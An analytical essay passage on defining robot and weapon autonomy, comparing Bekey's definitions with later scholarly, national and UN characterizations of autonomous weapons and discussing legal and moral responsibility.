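Lin and colleagues say that their definition is not meant to deal with free will, personhood, political rights or moral (as distinct from legal) responsibility, or to settle whether machines can really think. Chapter 5, on law and responsibility, at first stays within these limits by treating robots as products, like toasters or cars. A court needs no theory of the machine's mind to find a manufacturer negligent for failing to warn of a danger or take proper care. The court can also divide the blame, for instance between a badly designed object-recognition program and a bad camera.

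The second half of the chapter returns to personhood. It calls children quasi-persons, because a child cannot sign a contract but killing one is murder, and suggests that robots may reach some similar status long before full personhood. The chapter returns to moral agency when it discusses criminal law, arguing that without a moral agent there can be harm but no guilt, and there is nobody to reform or deter. It draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who imagined an AI managing a trust and asked whether it could stand trial in its own right. The answer would depend on whether the AI was a moral agent and whether a court could punish it. The law can punish corporations, which aren't human, because a fine hurts an organization that exists to make money. A robot may have nothing comparable to lose. The chapter leaves open whether engineers could make genuine punishment possible.

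The 2008 report also discusses personhood and moral agency at length, but its definition of autonomy does not bear on those questions, because a machine does not become punishable by running unattended for longer. When the report says a case could be made for treating robots as culpable as they become "more autonomous", the phrase must refer to something nearer the top of the footnote's scale. Chapter 6 calls this Kantian autonomy, after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, and it means the freedom to choose one's own goals. The military robots the report describes would choose only the means to goals that people had set.

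### A robot in flight but not in firing

In the 2010 interview, Bekey applied the idea of partial autonomy to the word "robot" itself. He said the Predator is a robot in its takeoff, navigation, landing and stability, but not in its use as a weapon if a human decides to fire. If the machine made that decision, it would be a robot in firing as well. In 2008, its navigation had been enough to make the whole aircraft a robot. The later version is more informative because it identifies which decisions people have handed over. In this version, "areas" also means functions, and the definition implies that an aircraft could become a robot in one more respect through a software change alone.

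Functions are not always so easy to separate. Bekey described a robot whose commander orders it to destroy a house where dangerous enemy soldiers are staying. The robot can see through the walls and finds many children inside, and its rules require it to avoid civilian casualties as far as possible. He thought a robot with the computers of the day would most likely lock up and "freeze in place".

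The 2008 report had told the same story, but in that version the robot refuses the order. Lin and colleagues asked whether the officer should defer to a machine that may know more about the situation, and who would be responsible for what happened next. They also asked whether human soldiers would then have more grounds for refusing orders. A robot could disobey without great intelligence if it had a rule that took priority over the officer's orders.

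Engineers could prevent the freeze by ranking the rules in advance, as Asimov did with his laws. Under the 2008 definition, a ranking chosen before activation is not external control, but the officer's order is. A robot that refused to attack would therefore look independent of human direction, although it would be following the people who ranked its rules instead of the officer.

In *Robots in War*, a shorter version of the report published as a book chapter, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) repeated the story of the house and the aim of guiding research. They left out the definition of autonomy, and a footnote refers readers to Bekey's textbook for autonomous robotics in general. The closest they come to a definition is in the opening, which describes autonomous robots as mobile machines that can make decisions, such as to fire on a target, without human intervention. This description is from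 the report, with small changes. Later they say that the Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against missiles, seems to operate completely autonomously because it makes attack decisions without human approval. Both passages focus on who decides to shoot, much like the US policy definition of an autonomous weapon system, and neither requires the machine to operate for an extended period. The Phalanx doesn't fit the opening description, though, because it isn't mobile, as the system is fixed to the deck and only the gun swivels.

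## Does the definition help decide questions about weapons and responsibility?

The clearest case of researchers taking up Bekey's definition comes from civilian robotics. Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014) quote it in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, alongside other definitions of autonomy for robots and software agents. They concluded that the word had no settled meaning and combined parts of these definitions into their own, in which a robot's autonomy is the extent to which it can sense its surroundings, plan, and act to reach a task's goal without external control. They kept Bekey's condition about control but made it a matter of degree, and they dropped his requirement that the robot operate for "extended periods".

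Their scale has ten levels, based on whether the person or the robot senses, plans and acts. At the bottom, the person does all three. "Batch processing", in the middle, means that a person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. Higher up, a person names a goal, such as a destination, and the robot works out the rest. At the top, nobody intervenes. Honda's humanoids, which repeated their steps after an operator had started them, would probably belong near batch processing, which is a more informative description than Bekey's "not very autonomous".

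*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (2024) criticises scales of this kind for measuring only how much people are involved. If people hesitate to deal with a robot, a researcher who thinks of autonomy as a lack of user control will blame the loss of control, while one who thinks of it as a sophisticated mind will blame the robot's threatening intelligence. Bekey's definition has the same limitation because it is also mainly about the absence of control.

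Other texts resemble Bekey's only in wording. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* (2026) quotes a definition containing "without external control", but the wording matches Beer, Fisk and Rogers, so any influence from Bekey is indirect. The 2012 US policy on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "once activated", and Lin, Bekey and Abney had written "once the machine is activated" in a 2008 report for the department that issued the policy. But the policy does not credit the report, and "activated" is an ordinary word for switching a weapon on, so the similarity does not establish that the policy drew on the report.

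### Goals and uncertainties

Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, also requires a system to manage without "external intervention". He traces his approach to his own papers on autonomous spacecraft from 1988, so he did not need Bekey for it. According to Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, calling a system autonomous is like calling a solution optimal, which means nothing until someone says what it is optimal for. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals $G$ and a set of uncertainties $U$, if it can achieve those goals by itself in spite of those uncertainties. Its level of autonomy is

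$$L = m(G) \times m(U),$$

where $m$ stands for some measure of the size of each set.

A car's cruise control has one goal, to hold a steady speed despite hills, wind, and differences in road surface and engine temperature. An automated airport train has a more ambitious goal, but its rails and barriers prevent most unexpected events. A car crossing a city has to deal with pedestrians, traffic lights and other drivers changing lanes without warning, so Antsaklis considers it much harder to automate than the train.

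This approach handles several cases that gave Bekey's definition trouble. The early factory arm that replayed a painter's movements could run all day with nobody directing it, but it coped with almost no uncertainty, so its level is close to zero. A thermostat has a low level because it has a single goal and faces little uncertainty besides the weather and open windows. A rock has no goals. Bekey's definition measures these differences only indirectly, through its condition about time.

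The formula is also better for judging how much outside help is too much. Antsaklis holds that the more intervention a system needs, the less uncertainty it can handle alone. A robot that receives a new destination every hour therefore loses some autonomy, whereas under Bekey's "without any form of external control", taken literally, it would not be autonomous at all.

The difficulty is in $m$. Antsaklis suggests entropy, a mathematical measure of unpredictability, for the uncertainties, but goals are harder to put on one scale. A robot that can do everything another can, under all the same conditions and more, is more autonomous whatever the units, but most pairs of machines can't be ranked this way. In an invented example, a factory cell has 20 tasks and copes with 2 kinds of disturbance, while a delivery robot has 2 tasks and copes with 20 kinds. Both score 40, though few people would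 call them equally autonomous. The formula is most useful for comparing machines that do the same job.

Antsaklis deliberately omits from his definition how a system achieves its goals, including whether it uses clever sensors or artificial intelligence. He notes that Beer, Fisk and Rogers include the means in theirs. An advantage of omitting them is that people could decide whether a land mine is autonomous without settling whether it "thinks", a question argued over in the 2008 report.

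Gammelli and colleagues' 2026 textbook puts more weight on decisions, treating autonomy as a part of automation in which the machine actively decides what to do. A welding robot may use feedback to correct its movements, so engineers haven't prescribed every motor command, but they have designed the factory around it and anticipated the variations it will meet. The textbook calls this joint design of robot and workspace a hallmark of classical automation. An autonomous robot has to work with weaker assumptions about its surroundings. This distinction gives no number, unlike the formula, but it partly solves the problem that almost any machine would satisfy Bekey's definition in a carefully prepared room, because it separates what the robot does from what people have done to the room.

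### A missile with ten seconds to choose

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without "further intervention by a human ...". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A January 2023 revision kept this test but dropped the word "human" before "operator". The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

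Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, gave a similar definition in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015). She defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on conclusions it draws from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints. Requiring the system to draw conclusions from gathered information also helps exclude devices that simply go off when touched. She argued that armed forces already had autonomous weapons.

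Neither definition mentions how long the weapon runs. A crew might, for example, fire a missile at a stretch of road where they expect enemy vehicles, without anyone picking out a particular one. In its last ten seconds of flight, the missile scans the road, compares what it detects with stored shapes, selects one of several vehicles and dives at it. The crew cannot call the missile back, and its software does not learn.

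This missile fails the 2005 definition, because ten seconds is not an extended period on any normal reading. A cruise missile that flies for an hour towards a building chosen by an officer fits the definition much better, because it steers itself for far longer. A regulator needs the opposite ranking, because the officer has looked at the building and decided to destroy it, while nobody has checked the first missile's target, a vehicle that might be a school bus. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon, and contrasts it with weapons that only deliver force to a target a person has already chosen.

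Ten seconds is also a long time for a computer. Gammelli and colleagues describe a small drone that checks camera images about 30 times a second, plans its motion about 10 times a second and adjusts its flight about 200 times a second. At those rates, a machine would check 300 images, make 100 plans and issue 2,000 flight commands in ten seconds. A person would have little chance to notice a mistake, let alone correct it. Bekey's time requirement makes sense for a household robot that has to keep moving around furniture, but a weapon can make its most important decision almost immediately.

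Governments have disagreed about cases like this one. Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) compares twelve definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020. Seven of them are enough to show how much the wording matters.

| Source of the definition | What the weapon must do or be | The ten-second missile |
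|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Select and engage targets once activated | Included |
| Red Cross, 2016 | Select and attack targets without human intervention | Included |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Select targets that match set criteria, in an attack nobody can stop | Included |
| Norway, 2017 | Search for, identify and attack targets, outside tight limits of place and time | Possibly excluded |
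| France, 2016 | Have no link to the chain of command; a future system | Probably excluded |
| United Kingdom, 2016 and 2018 | Understand higher-level intent | Excluded |
| China, 2018 | Be lethal, unstoppable and indiscriminate, act without human control, and learn | Excluded |

Taddeo and Blanchard object that the British and French approach concerns weapons that do not exist. A government can promise never to build a machine that understands a commander's intent and still build any number of missiles like the one above. The fully autonomous moral agent at the top of the 2008 report's scale would be an equally poor basis for regulation.

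Norway's definition partly supports Bekey's time requirement, because it excludes highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within very tight limits of space and time. The longer a weapon searches, the more the situation can change after the commander decides to launch it. A missile that scans a road for ten seconds is less likely to meet an unexpected convoy of refugees than one that circles for six hours. Operating time therefore affects how dangerous an autonomous weapon is. But Bekey made long operation a condition for being autonomous at all, so his definition excludes short-lived weapons instead of ranking them as less risky.

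Bekey and his co-authors have a good reply in the 2008 definition, which requires autonomy only "in some areas of operation". If "areas" means functions, one can judge a weapon's autonomy in selecting targets separately from its autonomy in navigation. Bekey did this in 2010, when he said the Predator was a robot in flight but not in firing. Taddeo and Blanchard describe the reverse case, a weapon that people steer but that selects and attacks targets by itself, and count it as an autonomous weapon. Both approaches raise the question of which decisions people have handed over to the machine.

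The 2008 definition comes close to the US definition, but it needs two changes to match it. It has to name target selection as the area that matters, because a missile that can hold its altitude already satisfies "some areas". It also has to drop the requirement of extended periods, which it kept from Bekey's 2005 definition and which still excludes the ten-second missile.

Bekey also differs from Taddeo and Blanchard over control. They argue that autonomy and human control are compatible, because a machine that needs no intervention may still have a supervisor who can step in. The US definition is consistent with this, since it includes weapons that an operator can override. Bekey defined autonomy by the absence of external control, so it is unclear whether a robot that an operator can stop would count. The most sensible reading of "capable" in his definition is that a robot is autonomous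 if it could manage alone, which removes most of the disagreement.

### What the UN talks agreed

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Paragraph 25 of the report contains a working characterization of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

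The experts' draft from the previous December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to the Lieber Institute, the group had argued for two years over whether to include "identify". The word matters because "select" alone is ambiguous. Taddeo and Blanchard report the scholar Heather Roff's objection that the US definition does not make clear whether selecting a target includes detecting it. Much of the ethical problem disappears if a person detects the target.

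Shortly before the group adopted the final text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stressed that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A drone built mainly for surveillance would therefore count if it could also find and attack a target alone. Bekey's definition also begins with what a system is capable of, although he was thinking of survival and useful work.

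The chair, In den Bosch, also addressed a version of the programmer objection, the worry that a machine following somebody's program is under that person's control. The December draft had stated that a weapon is not excluded merely because an operator sets the parameters of its targets. In den Bosch then explained that if the people planning an attack have picked out a specific set of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, the weapon is not making the choice that concerns the group. If they give it only a category and it determines which objects in that category to attack, it still counts. The ten-second missile therefore counts, because "vehicles of these shapes" is a category.

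The chair's distinction improves on the 2008 definition because it depends on how much of the choice the instruction leaves to the machine. Under the 2008 definition, entering one ship's identity and entering "any warship" would count as the same kind of instruction, since in both cases the commander has finished giving instructions before activation.

Before the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft characterization "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. Bargaining continued almost to the end, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated one day before the adoption. A few days later, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute (United Nations, transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to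 the Convention*). Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Turkey had already stated on record that it considered the characterization descriptive and open to revision.

Countries agreed on the wording but not on rules. In November seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. The United States had already had its own workable definition for fourteen years, so a lack of definitions was probably not the main obstacle.

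### Who is responsible for what the robot does?

Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), think the word "autonomy" misleads people about responsibility. It is a metaphor when applied to robots, taken from human beings who make up their own minds. Writers on military robots then treat the robot's autonomy as a black box that nobody needs to examine, and worry that no person will be responsible for what the robot does. Noorman and Johnson look at what engineers mean by the word and how they build autonomy into a machine. People decide which tasks to hand over, within what limits, and how to test the result. The question is then how to divide responsibility among the people who made those decisions.

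This mistake is easier to make with the 2005 definition than with the US one. The 2005 phrase "without any form of external control" suggests that people are no longer involved, even though they wrote the robot's software and chose where to use it. The US phrase "without further intervention" at least implies that somebody intervened earlier.

In *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (2013), the computer scientist Thomas Hellström introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can manage on its own. He argues that as this power grows, and especially as robots learn, people will increasingly blame the robots themselves. He wants researchers to study this tendency early so that designers can counteract it where it is unwelcome. His argument is partly a prediction about human psychology, and people can blame a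 machine that is not at fault.

Hellström emphasises learning, which the 2008 definition does not take into account. A robot with fixed software and one that changes its own behaviour in the field can satisfy the definition equally well. But states that are party to an addition to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and Taddeo and Blanchard cite the concern that a weapon that keeps learning is no longer the system the reviewers tested. If it then attacks the wrong people, its engineers can say with some justice that they did not foresee the attack. A critic can answer that they are responsible for choosing to release a weapon whose behaviour they could not foresee.

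The roboticist Robin Murphy separates computational autonomy from political autonomy. A machine has computational autonomy if its program can carry out a delegated task and adjust to circumstances within set bounds. Political autonomy is self-government, the standing to decide for oneself what to do. Antsaklis gives the Greek roots of the word as "self" and "law", which fit the political meaning much better than the computational one. The ten-second missile has computational autonomy in choosing a vehicle, but it has no political autonomy because it cannot decide that the war is wrong or choose not to explode. Someone who mistakes computational autonomy for political autonomy will conclude that the missile is to blame, or that nobody is.

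Lin, Bekey and Abney can fairly reply that they defined autonomy for a limited purpose and said the definition was not meant to settle moral responsibility. Engineers often give ordinary words technical meanings. In physics, for example, "work" has nothing to do with employment. This reply succeeds against anyone who accuses them of inferring a robot's guilt from how long it runs.

It is less successful at showing that the definition was useful to the Navy, which had paid for advice about risk and ethics. A court investigating an attack by the ten-second missile would want to know who chose the stretch of road, who stored the vehicle shapes, and who approved the weapon after testing. All of these people acted before the launch, but the 2008 definition covers only what happens "once the machine is activated".
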